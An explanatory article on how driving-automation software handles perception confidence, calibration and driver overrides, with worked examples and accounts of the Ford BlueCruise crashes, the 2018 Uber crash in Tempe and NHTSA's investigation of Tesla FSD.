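# How driving automation should respond when a driver warns it or takes over, and how misplaced confidence makes it fail

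## What the car believes, and what a driver can tell it

Driving automation is hardware and software that steers a road vehicle, controls its speed, or does both, for minutes or hours at a stretch. Some systems assist a driver who must keep watching the road, while others do all the driving within conditions that the manufacturer sets. Both kinds rely on software that estimates the car's surroundings from sensor data, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. A person in the driver's seat who notices an error can brake, steer, press the accelerator, switch the system off or, in some cars, speak to it. The software must then determine what the input means, how far to revise the estimate, and who controls the car.

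### From the sensors to the brakes

A car is doing 70 mph on a motorway at night, and a truck is stopped in its lane 200 metres ahead. The car will reach it in just over six seconds.

Most driving software has four parts: perception, prediction, planning and control (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, 2026). Perception takes in images from cameras, distances and closing speeds from radar and, in some cars, a cloud of points from lidar, a laser scanner. It turns these into objects, each usually represented as a three-dimensional box with a class (such as "truck"), a position, a size and an orientation (*Query2Uncertainty*, 2026). Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering angle and brake pressure.

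Confidence starts in perception, where the detector gives each box a score. Suppose the truck's box gets 0.55. Detectors also produce many weak candidates, so engineers set an operating threshold and the software deletes every box that scores below it. If the threshold is 0.6, the software deletes the truck's box, and the planner receives an empty lane when it might have received a lane with an even chance of a truck in it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector by Oksuz and colleagues that erred mostly by missing objects when tested on road images unlike those it had trained on. Misses are hard for later stages to handle because nobody can correct the score of a deleted box. In the stop-sign trials of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which included rain, darkness and partly hidden signs, confidence also sometimes rose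 and then fell, and sometimes came very late.

Even if the truck's detection passes the threshold, its confidence score may not be passed on. According to Shah and colleagues, most automated vehicles run without capturing uncertainty, even where individual modules produce very uncertain outputs. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) likewise finds no principled way, in existing designs, to carry uncertainty from perception to the planner. *SUPER-AD* (2025) reports that the planners in end-to-end systems, which train perception and planning together, also have no means of recognising a doubtful scene. Each of these papers proposes a remedy and so has some reason to portray existing systems as bad, and manufacturers publish little about their production software.

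Where the figure does reach the planner, it becomes distance. The planner that Shah and colleagues built receives, for every nearby vehicle, a predicted position $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how widely the true position may scatter around it. It then draws the ellipse

$$(y-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)\le\beta$$

with $\beta$ large enough for the ellipse to contain the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, enlarges it to allow for the size of both vehicles, and keeps the car outside the result. At a probability of 95%, a standard deviation of half a metre in every direction gives an ellipse that reaches about 1.2 metres from the predicted centre. A standard deviation of two metres gives 4.9. A predictor that reports the first when the second is true has given away more than three and a half metres of clearance.

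The same team ran this planner in simulation with two closely related prediction models, one trained on the perception system's class probabilities (70% truck, 30% van, for instance) and the other only on position and motion. Over an eight-second horizon, the first scored 0.79 on the benchmark's overall measure and the second 0.55. Average time to collision was 2.5 seconds with the first and 1.2 with the second. But the benchmark supplied no class probabilities, so the first model could not use them during the test, and the two models had identical measured calibration error at that horizon. The experiment is decent evidence that the shape of a predicted uncertainty changes how a planner drives, but weaker evidence that passing class probabilities forward makes driving safer.

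*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It examines how two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, struck stationary cars at over 70 mph in early 2024, killing three people. The recorders showed that neither the drivers nor the systems braked or steered to avoid the crashes. Automatic emergency braking in these cars acts only on combined camera and radar data, and only when confidence is high. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary target at such speeds at night.

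Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving. Ford says this is to avoid false alarms, because the system can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and braking suddenly for a bridge endangers the traffic behind. Above that speed, the cruise control would therefore not have braked for our truck, however high the confidence figure. The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, and that the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car contributed to one of them.

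### What a confidence figure is worth

A confidence figure is useful only so far as it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. Suppose that on a hundred occasions the software estimates a 90% chance that the lane is clear. The software is calibrated if the lane was clear on about ninety of them, overconfident if it was clear on seventy, and underconfident if it was clear on ninety-nine. A single occasion cannot show which is true, because a truck in the lane after a 90% estimate may be the one case in ten.

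A detector's confidence scores can be well calibrated even when it detects objects poorly. In work by Kuzucu and colleagues, which *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also reviews, a statistical correction brought a detector's scores closer to its real hit rate on foggy street scenes, but fog still made it worse at locating objects. *Query2Uncertainty* notes that such corrections, when fitted on familiar data, fail once conditions change. The confidence score is therefore least trustworthy in bad weather and on unusual roads, which is also where drivers report taking over.

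In the Philadelphia crash, the second of the two Ford cases, the car's monitoring camera rated the driver attentive, with high confidence, for the last five seconds before the crash. NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. One confident mistake does not prove bad calibration, but investigators traced this one to a standing limitation of the monitor. It could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something between her and the road, so it would repeat the mistake for any driver who held a phone in the same place.

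### Who has to watch

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels usually used to describe how a driver and a car divide the work of driving. They run from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The levels matter here because they specify who must watch the road and who must be able to intervene.

Up to and including Level 2, the human watches the road and takes over when needed. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, tells people that they are driving whenever such features are on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they aren't steering. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. At Level 3, the automated driving system watches the road and the person may look away, but SAE International's chart (2022) says, "When the feature requests, you must drive". At Levels 4 and 5, the system never requires anyone to take over. Emergency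 braking is not part of these levels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes features that only warn, and notes that crash-avoidance features may accompany automation at any level.

A person may be allowed to intervene without having a duty to do so. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips on which a person may drive but doesn't have to from trips on which a person may not drive at all. On the first kind of trip, someone who looked up from a book half a second ago can press the brake, and the level number doesn't indicate how much weight the car should give that press.

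### What each input conveys

Level 2 rules on driver input are fairly specific. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that drafts vehicle rules for many countries, defines an override as a temporary intervention through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. It gives the driver's input priority during the override.

| Input | What the system can infer | What stays open | Effect under the regulation |
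|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | The driver wants less speed, and roughly how urgently | Hazard, missed exit, unease or a slip of the foot | Braking harder than the system releases speed control until the driver reactivates it |
| Accelerator | The driver wants more speed than the system is giving | Whether the system is slowing for nothing or the driver has missed something | Overrides speed control; assistance then resumes |
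| Steering wheel | The driver wants a different path, and on which side | Avoiding an object, adjusting lane position or resting an arm | Releases steering assistance, though the system may tolerate small corrections |
| Off switch | The driver wants no assistance | Whether the road has anything to do with it | Works at any time; no other system may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control |
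| Voice | Potentially the object, the place and the reason | Whether the speaker is right, and what the car should do about it | Not among the override controls |

A driver who sees the stopped truck will most likely brake, but braking only signals "slow down" and gives no reason. The software ought to revise its picture of the lane if the driver is braking for the truck, but that picture may be correct if the driver just wants the next exit. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users and collected dozens of reasons for switching the automation off or stepping in. Some concerned the road or the car's behaviour, such as an expected failure, a jerk of the wheel, or a drift towards adjacent traffic. Others had nothing to do with whether the car had perceived the road correctly, such as an uncomfortable passenger, embarrassment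 in front of other drivers, or a wish to enjoy driving. The interviewees came from online Tesla communities and 91% were men, so the study shows how varied the reasons are but provides little evidence of how common each one is.

A driver can supply the missing reason by speaking. "There's a truck stopped in our lane" identifies an object and its location, which pressing a pedal cannot do. The warning alone does not change the car's motion. But speech can also be ambiguous. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, imagines a car that asks its driver to look up at roadworks. The driver glances at the road and replies, "I'm ready". The reply may reflect readiness to drive, confidence in the car, or willingness to cooperate. Feng adds that a car's ability to reason and converse does not determine who is driving or who must step in when it fails.

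### Five ways of "ignoring the driver"

Drivers who complain that a car ignored them may be describing any of five faults. The examples here are invented.

- The system does not sense the input. A driver shouts "Truck!" in a car whose microphone has no connection to the driving software.
- The system resists the input. A driver turns the wheel towards the hard shoulder and the lane-centring motor pushes it back.
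- The system accepts the input only in part. A driver brakes and assumes that everything is off, but only the speed control has let go and the car is still steering.
- The system accepts the input too late. A driver presses the off switch during a lane change and gets the wheel back once the car is in the other lane.
- The system accepts the input and learns nothing from it. A driver brakes for a broken-down truck, and the next morning the car approaches the same truck at the same speed.

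The repairs have almost nothing in common. Connecting a microphone does not help when the steering motor is too strong, and weakening the motor does not give the car information about yesterday's truck. Partial acceptance is not necessarily a defect, since the UNECE rules tie the brake to speed control and the wheel to steering assistance. It is dangerous when the driver expects one input to release both.

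The two Ford crashes fit none of the five headings, because the recorders show no driver input that the cars could have ignored. That finding depends on what the cars store. Ford's BlueCruise module logs detection confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, and any driver override of emergency braking five times a second, but it keeps only the last two seconds before a crash. For the three seconds before that, investigators in Philadelphia had to rely on other modules, such as the airbag controller.

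### Yielding and weighing

One obvious policy for the car approaching the truck is to yield to every input. Such a car stops braking when a driver who hasn't seen the truck presses the accelerator, and it changes course when someone's knee knocks the wheel. Filtering out accidental inputs requires thresholds, and any threshold will also block some deliberate ones.

The other policy is to weigh each input against the system's confidence, which protects against an accidental knock from a knee or a mistake by an inattentive driver, but depends on that confidence being accurate. Suppose the software ignores a brake press whenever it puts the chance of a clear lane above 95%. If the lane is actually clear in only 80% of those cases, something is in the lane in the other 20%, which is when an attentive driver would brake. An overconfident system built this way ignores correct inputs and has no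 internal sign that it is wrong.

At Level 2, the regulation favors yielding to the driver, which makes sense where the driver is responsible. It determines who controls the car for the moment but doesn't change the car's estimate of whether the lane is clear. A car can give up speed control the instant the driver touches the brake and still put the chance that the lane is clear at 95%. If the driver then presses "resume" with the truck still ahead, the car will speed up towards it.

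## Checking whether the system's confidence is justified

When a driver brakes, the system's conflicting estimate deserves some weight if estimates it makes with 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time, but much less if they are correct only 80% of the time. The driver can't tell how reliable the system's confidence is, but engineers can if they have enough recorded driving. They need a large set of past estimates, the confidence the software gave to each, and the correct answers, which usually come from people who label the recordings by hand.

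### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check a detector's confidence on such recordings, an engineer groups the boxes it has drawn into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its boxes that were right. A box normally counts as right if it has the correct class and overlaps the labelled object by more than a set amount. A stricter overlap rule makes the same detector look more overconfident, so calibration figures from studies with different rules aren't comparable.

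| Average confidence | Boxes | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated detector has every point on the diagonal. All three of this detector's points fall below the diagonal, so it is overconfident in every bin. It is most overconfident in the middle bin, where its average confidence is 75% but only 60% of its predictions are correct.

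Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how many boxes each bin holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of boxes in bin $m$, and $N$ the total. For the table this gives

$$0.6\times0.05+0.3\times0.15+0.1\times0.05=0.08,$$

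so the stated confidence is off by eight percentage points on average.

The ECE formula drops the sign of each gap, so an underconfident detector could also score 0.08. It also gives every box the same weight, regardless of danger. If 20 of the 1,000 boxes were pedestrians, and the detector was overconfident by 0.40 on all of them, they would add only 0.008 to the total. A detector that gave every box a confidence of 0.77, the overall share of correct boxes in this example, would have an ECE of zero, but the planner could not use its scores to tell reliable detections from doubtful ones.

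Calibration error also depends on which boxes are included in the calculation. *Query2Uncertainty* averages its calibration errors over twelve confidence thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.60, which describes the detector in general, but a car on the road runs at one threshold. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Kuzucu and colleagues found that common test protocols measure calibration on one set of detections and accuracy on another. They measured both on the boxes that pass the threshold, since a planner would receive only those.

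### Temperature scaling

The best-known repair for a miscalibrated model is temperature scaling. Before a classifier reports probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before that step:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

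A $T$ of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A $T$ above 1 pulls them closer together, which lowers the highest one, and a $T$ below 1 does the opposite. To choose $T$, engineers freeze the trained model, run it on labelled recordings it did not train on, and find the value that makes the true labels most probable. The car then uses that $T$ for every estimate.

If we treat each score in the table as the probability that a box is right rather than wrong, and assume that every box has exactly its bin's average score, the best $T$ is about 1.45. It changes 0.95 to 0.88, 0.75 to 0.68 and 0.55 to 0.53, and lowers the ECE from 0.08 to just under 0.04. The top bin is now slightly underconfident, at 0.88 against a true 0.90, because the same $T$ applies to all three bins.

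In this yes-or-no case, the correction never changes the order of the boxes, so a truck that scored below most other boxes still does. But engineers have to reset the operating threshold when they correct the scores. If they leave it at 0.7, the 300 boxes that used to pass with a score of 0.75 will score 0.68, and the software will delete all of them, including 180 real objects that it detected before the correction.

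The more serious weakness is that $T$ reflects only how overconfident the model was on the recordings used to fit it. Suppose the car drives into fog, where only 70% of the boxes with a raw score of 0.95 are right. The software still divides by 1.45 and reports 0.88. Finding a better $T$ would take labelled examples from this fog, which the car doesn't have while driving. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors outside their training conditions, notes that temperature scaling assumes validation data from the same distribution as the data the model will face. It adds that confidence can be too high or too low, and that the error can differ by class, object size and image region. A single $T$ cannot correct a detector that has become overconfident about distant pedestrians and underconfident about nearby trucks.

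Some methods try to calibrate a model for new conditions without labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that the existing methods it examined all work from the original data and overestimate the model's accuracy on the new data. Its alternative calibrates directly on the new, unlabelled data, using a more realistic estimate of accuracy there. This approach seems promising, although an accuracy estimate made without labels can still be wrong.

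### How large the errors get

The effect of changed conditions is easiest to see in simple image recognition. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) calibrated a network on two collections of digit images and tested it on a third, which also contained ordinary digits and differed only in where the images came from. Expected calibration error (ECE) was under 2% on the familiar collections and 16.2% on the new one. A version of ECE calculated separately for each digit rose from 0.39% to 3.14%.

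*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared several detectors on road scenes in clear weather, rain, fog, snow and darkness. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them, had an ECE of 0.2017 in clear weather, so its confidence scores were already off by about twenty percentage points on average. Its ECE was 0.2843 in rain, and was also higher in fog, snow and darkness than in clear weather. The YOLO family of detectors, which locate and classify objects in a single pass, had low error in every condition. The paper concludes that confidence becomes less reliable the further conditions move from the training data. Its YOLO results are an exception, so the choice of detector seems to matter at least as much as the weather.

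Three-dimensional detection is harder to calibrate. *Query2Uncertainty* used nuScenes, a driving dataset with ten object classes, many of them small and close together, such as traffic cones and barriers. Earlier work had used KITTI, an older dataset with three classes. Two methods that build calibration into training, both designed for flat images, struggled to improve on the uncorrected detectors. The paper also measured regression calibration, which is how well the stated uncertainty in a box's position or size matches the actual errors. On familiar data, the paper's own variant of temperature scaling beat the plain version on this measure in almost every comparison.

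*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reviews work by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a detector on one set of road images, nuImages, and tested it on another, BDD45K. They tuned a separate threshold for each class, but on validation images that resembled the training data. Kuzucu and colleagues tuned theirs the same way before testing on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset with artificial fog added. Neither procedure guarantees any particular rate of missed objects once conditions change.

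### What is different on the road

**An object that the detector never finds has no confidence score.** Suppose the recordings behind the table contained 900 real objects, of which the detector found 770 and missed 130. If there had been another 130 objects and the detector had missed those too, the ECE would still be 0.08, because it is calculated only from the same 1,000 boxes. A report of calibration should therefore also give the miss rate, measured at the threshold the car uses.

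Errors in successive frames also tend to occur together. For example, suppose a camera delivers ten frames a second and a detector misses a given truck in one frame out of ten. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the truck for a full second would be one in ten billion. But if low sun causes the misses and stays in the camera's view for the whole second, the chance is close to one in ten. Software that combines the frames as if they were independent counts one piece of evidence as ten and becomes extremely confident.

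The same problem affects the test itself. The 600 boxes in the table's top bin might show 600 different vehicles, or 20 vehicles for 30 frames each. With 600 independent boxes, the gap between 0.95 and 0.90 is about four standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. With 20 vehicles that the detector gets either entirely right or entirely wrong, the same gap is less than one standard error and could be due to chance. A calibration study should report how many separate objects and drives it contains, not just how many boxes.

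Even a perfectly calibrated detector can make the planner overconfident, because the planner treats the road as definitely empty wherever a detection scores below the operating threshold. If boxes scored at 0.55 fall below that threshold, the planner will be wrong about 55 in 100 of them.

Combining estimates can also make the system overconfident. A gap in traffic may be safe only if the software is right about all five vehicles around it. If it has a 95% chance of being right about each vehicle, and the errors are independent, it is right about all five only 77% of the time. A planner that uses 95% as its confidence in all five together is overconfident, even though each separate 95% figure was correct.

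Before engineers can check whether an end-to-end model's confidence is justified, they have to define what makes a path right. One sensible definition is that the car could follow it without a collision or a sudden correction. Engineers can check this in simulation, but the result then depends on the simulated traffic. On the road, if the driver brakes, nobody learns what the car would have done. The drives with interventions are also the ones where the confidence is most in doubt, so leaving them out of the calibration set would make the system look better than it is.

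Good calibration in one module is also limited evidence that the whole system will drive well. Shah and colleagues compared two prediction models with equal measured calibration error, yet the same planner scored much higher in simulation with one than with the other.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 modified by Uber for testing struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's developmental automated driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software detected and classified her.

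| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
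| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car slowed slightly near the end for a right turn on its planned route, not because of her.

The software detected the woman in plenty of time and tracked her until the crash, but it mispredicted her path. It predicted an object's path from the typical goal for its class and its tracking history, the list of its earlier detected positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using that history. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore treated her as an object that had just appeared, even though she had been walking steadily across the road. Objects classed as unknown had no goal either, so without a goal or a history, the software treated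 them as stationary.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could in principle predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The NTSB's timeline lists object classes and predicted paths but no probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate whether the detector was calibrated. But a label that keeps changing is evidence of uncertainty. The software treated each new label as settled when it predicted a path, and with each change it set aside the tracking history it could have used to correct the mistake. Several seconds of sideways movement would have been enough to predict a crossing without identifying the object. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact. Steady braking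 at about 3 m/s², which is firm but far from an emergency stop, would have stopped it before it reached her.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 m/s³. Uber had designed the software to then delay braking for one second, a period called action suppression. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take control. The software did not alert her when the second began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. Ford gives a similar reason for cruise control that, at high speed, does not slow for stationary vehicles.

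When the one-second delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The design did not allow it to brake at its maximum just to make a collision less severe. Even without the delay, the jerk limit would have kept braking from reaching 7 m/s² before impact, since braking that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to get there and only 1.2 were available. Tempe police calculated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.

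Uber had in effect decided that its software detected emergencies too unreliably to brake on. That may well have been fair, but the rule left the operator as the main safeguard for a second in which she got no warning that she was needed.

The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and both switched off whenever Uber's system was engaged. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking began at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

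Those results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. According to the NTSB report, the system worked for pedestrians at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. The simulated braking began at slightly over 43 mph, and slowing from there to under 10 mph exceeds the stated maximum reduction. Still, NTSB found that switching off these systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

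The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Phone records show she was streaming a television programme. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that controlled the test system, but the tablet's data show no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph and was about a third of a metre from the woman. She braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

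Her steering switched the automation off at once, so none of the five ways of ignoring a driver applies to this crash, but she steered too late to make a difference. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to guard against complacency.

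Uber afterwards changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as the system allowed even when that could only make a collision less severe. It also made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving. The NTSB recommended that Uber's test division finish setting up a formal safety management system. Another developer has since acquired the division, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation as closed on 26 April 2024.

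### Tesla and degraded visibility

Confidence figures fitted in clear weather may be wrong in fog, so a car needs a way to detect when its sensors are working poorly. Tesla has software for this, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether it works well enough.

The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It is driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The system is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has spoiled the camera images and alert the driver.

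NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian, and the other three involved Model 3s, according to the CarComplaints article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026 the agency closed the evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. It counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Electrek reports that the agency is examining six more incidents that may be related.

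In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In every further crash that emerged from Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA says these intermediate findings raise concerns, but it has not determined that the cars have a defect.

The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD has driven safely in fog or glare. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The number of cars covered by the investigation has grown from about 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation to about 3.2 million.

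Tesla's reply is known mainly through NHTSA's summary. The company started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the agency. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Newsday (2026) reported this as Tesla telling regulators that the three crashes would not have happened, a much stronger claim. Neither account has Tesla claiming that the update could have affected the other six crashes.

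Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a technique it calls direct photon counting keeps glare from degrading camera performance. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it did not know when that update had gone out or which cars had it.

NHTSA (2026) opened the engineering analysis to assess whether the system can detect poor visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond. An alert that arrives as the car hits something is too late, however much time a driver needs.

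In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for the confidence value that triggers each alert and how long the system takes to recognize that its view is obscured. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether updates meant to reduce false braking made the software miss more real hazards. Finally, it asks whether Tesla's public statements, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", match what the system can do.

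NHTSA wants counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses for two versions of the software that judges camera visibility. It could use these to calculate how often each version fails to notice bad visibility at the threshold Tesla chose. It could not draw a reliability diagram, which would require the confidence score for each case. But it would learn far more about the alleged defect from a miss rate in fog, glare and dust than it can from nine crashes.

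Tesla's answer to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published in October 2026, described the investigation as still under way. By then, there were no reports of a reply from Tesla, a recall or any other decision by NHTSA.

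## Working out what a driver's input says about the road

Calibration figures can't show whether a particular estimate is wrong. If the software reports a clear lane and the driver brakes hard, the braking is evidence that the lane may not be clear, and the software could use it to revise its estimate. What the car does after the driver releases the brake depends on that revision.

### Updating on a brake press

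Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. (A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.) If $H$ stands for a hazard ahead and $B$ for a hard press of the brake, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid B)}{P(\text{not }H\mid B)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(B\mid H)}{P(B\mid \text{not }H)}$$

After a driver brakes hard, the odds of a hazard equal the odds before the braking multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the driver is to brake hard when there is a hazard as when there isn't.

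Suppose the software estimates the probability of a hazard at 0.001, and the driver brakes hard in 80% of hazards and in 0.2% of clear moments. Both rates are invented, and a manufacturer would have to measure them from recorded drives. Hard braking then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.002, or 400, which raises the odds of a hazard from about 0.001 to 0.4, a probability of 0.29. If an overconfident system starts from a probability of one in a million, the same braking raises its estimate to only 0.0004.

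If a crash is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should keep braking when $200p>1-p$, which means at any probability above about 0.005. The system that started at 0.001 was below that threshold before the press and is far above it afterwards. The overconfident system's probability is still too low by a factor of twelve, so it will speed up towards the truck as soon as the driver lets it. It would need a likelihood ratio of 5,000 to keep braking, compared with 5 for the other system.

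Software that treats successive frames as independent can easily reach an estimate of one in a million by mistake. If its detector misses a truck in one frame out of ten, three empty frames divide the odds of a truck by 1,000, which lowers the probability from 0.001 to one in a million. If low sun caused all three misses, they should count as one, and the probability should have fallen only to about 0.0001. The driver's press would then raise it to nearly 0.04, which is enough to keep braking. Engineers could also make the overconfident car brake by lowering its threshold, but they would have to know how overconfident it is to choose the new threshold.

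When the starting probability is zero, the driver's input has no effect, since zero times any ratio is zero. Some research on inferring hazards from human behaviour has this limit. *People as Sensors* (2017) used driving-simulator data to infer from a driver's behaviour whether a pedestrian is hidden from the car's sensors. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) extends the idea to several drivers at once. It divides the road into cells and gives hidden cells a 0.5 probability of being occupied, while visible cells get 0 or 1 because it assumes the sensors are accurate. That is reasonable for filling in blind spots, but it would not help with a truck that the sensors had in view and missed. Both studies also concern drivers of other vehicles, not the automated car's own driver.

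### How far to trust the driver

Hard braking can be strong evidence of a hazard even when the driver misses many hazards. If the driver in the example brakes hard in only 40% of hazards, the likelihood ratio is 200 and the probability of a hazard after the driver brakes is 0.17. False alarms weaken the evidence more. If the driver instead brakes hard in 5% of clear moments, the ratio falls to 16 and the probability to 0.016. At 20%, the ratio is 4 and the probability is 0.004, which is no longer high enough to justify braking.

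Neither rate is fixed for a given driver. People brake hard for no hazard more often just before an exit, so hard braking there is weaker evidence of a hazard than it is on an empty straight. The car also changes the rates, because, as Feng points out, a car that prompts its driver helps to produce the behaviour it then observes. Suppose drivers who hear a collision alarm brake hard in 90% of real hazards and 60% of false alarms. The ratio is then 1.5. Software that still used a ratio of 400 would count the evidence that triggered the alarm twice, once when it sounded the alarm and again when the driver reacted to it.

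### What a driver's silence is worth

If an attentive driver would have braked for a hazard, the absence of braking is evidence that the road is clear. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the driver is looking. The table uses the earlier rates for a driver who is looking and assumes that one who isn't brakes hard in 0.2% of moments, whether or not there is a hazard. The probability of a hazard before considering the driver's input is 0.001.

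| Chance that the driver is looking | Ratio for a hard press | Hazard probability after it | Ratio for no press | Hazard probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 200 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 41 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.0009 |

Even when the driver is certainly looking, silence divides the odds of a hazard by only five, while a press multiplies them by 400. A factor of five can still change the decision when the system is uncertain. Suppose the software puts the probability of a hazard at 2%, enough to brake on, and the driver does nothing. If the driver is certainly looking, the probability drops to 0.4% and the car carries on. If there is only a 50% chance that the driver is looking, it drops to 1.2% and the car should still brake. Software that relied on the monitoring camera's mistaken rating of the driver in the Philadelphia crash would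 have treated her silence as evidence of a clear road.

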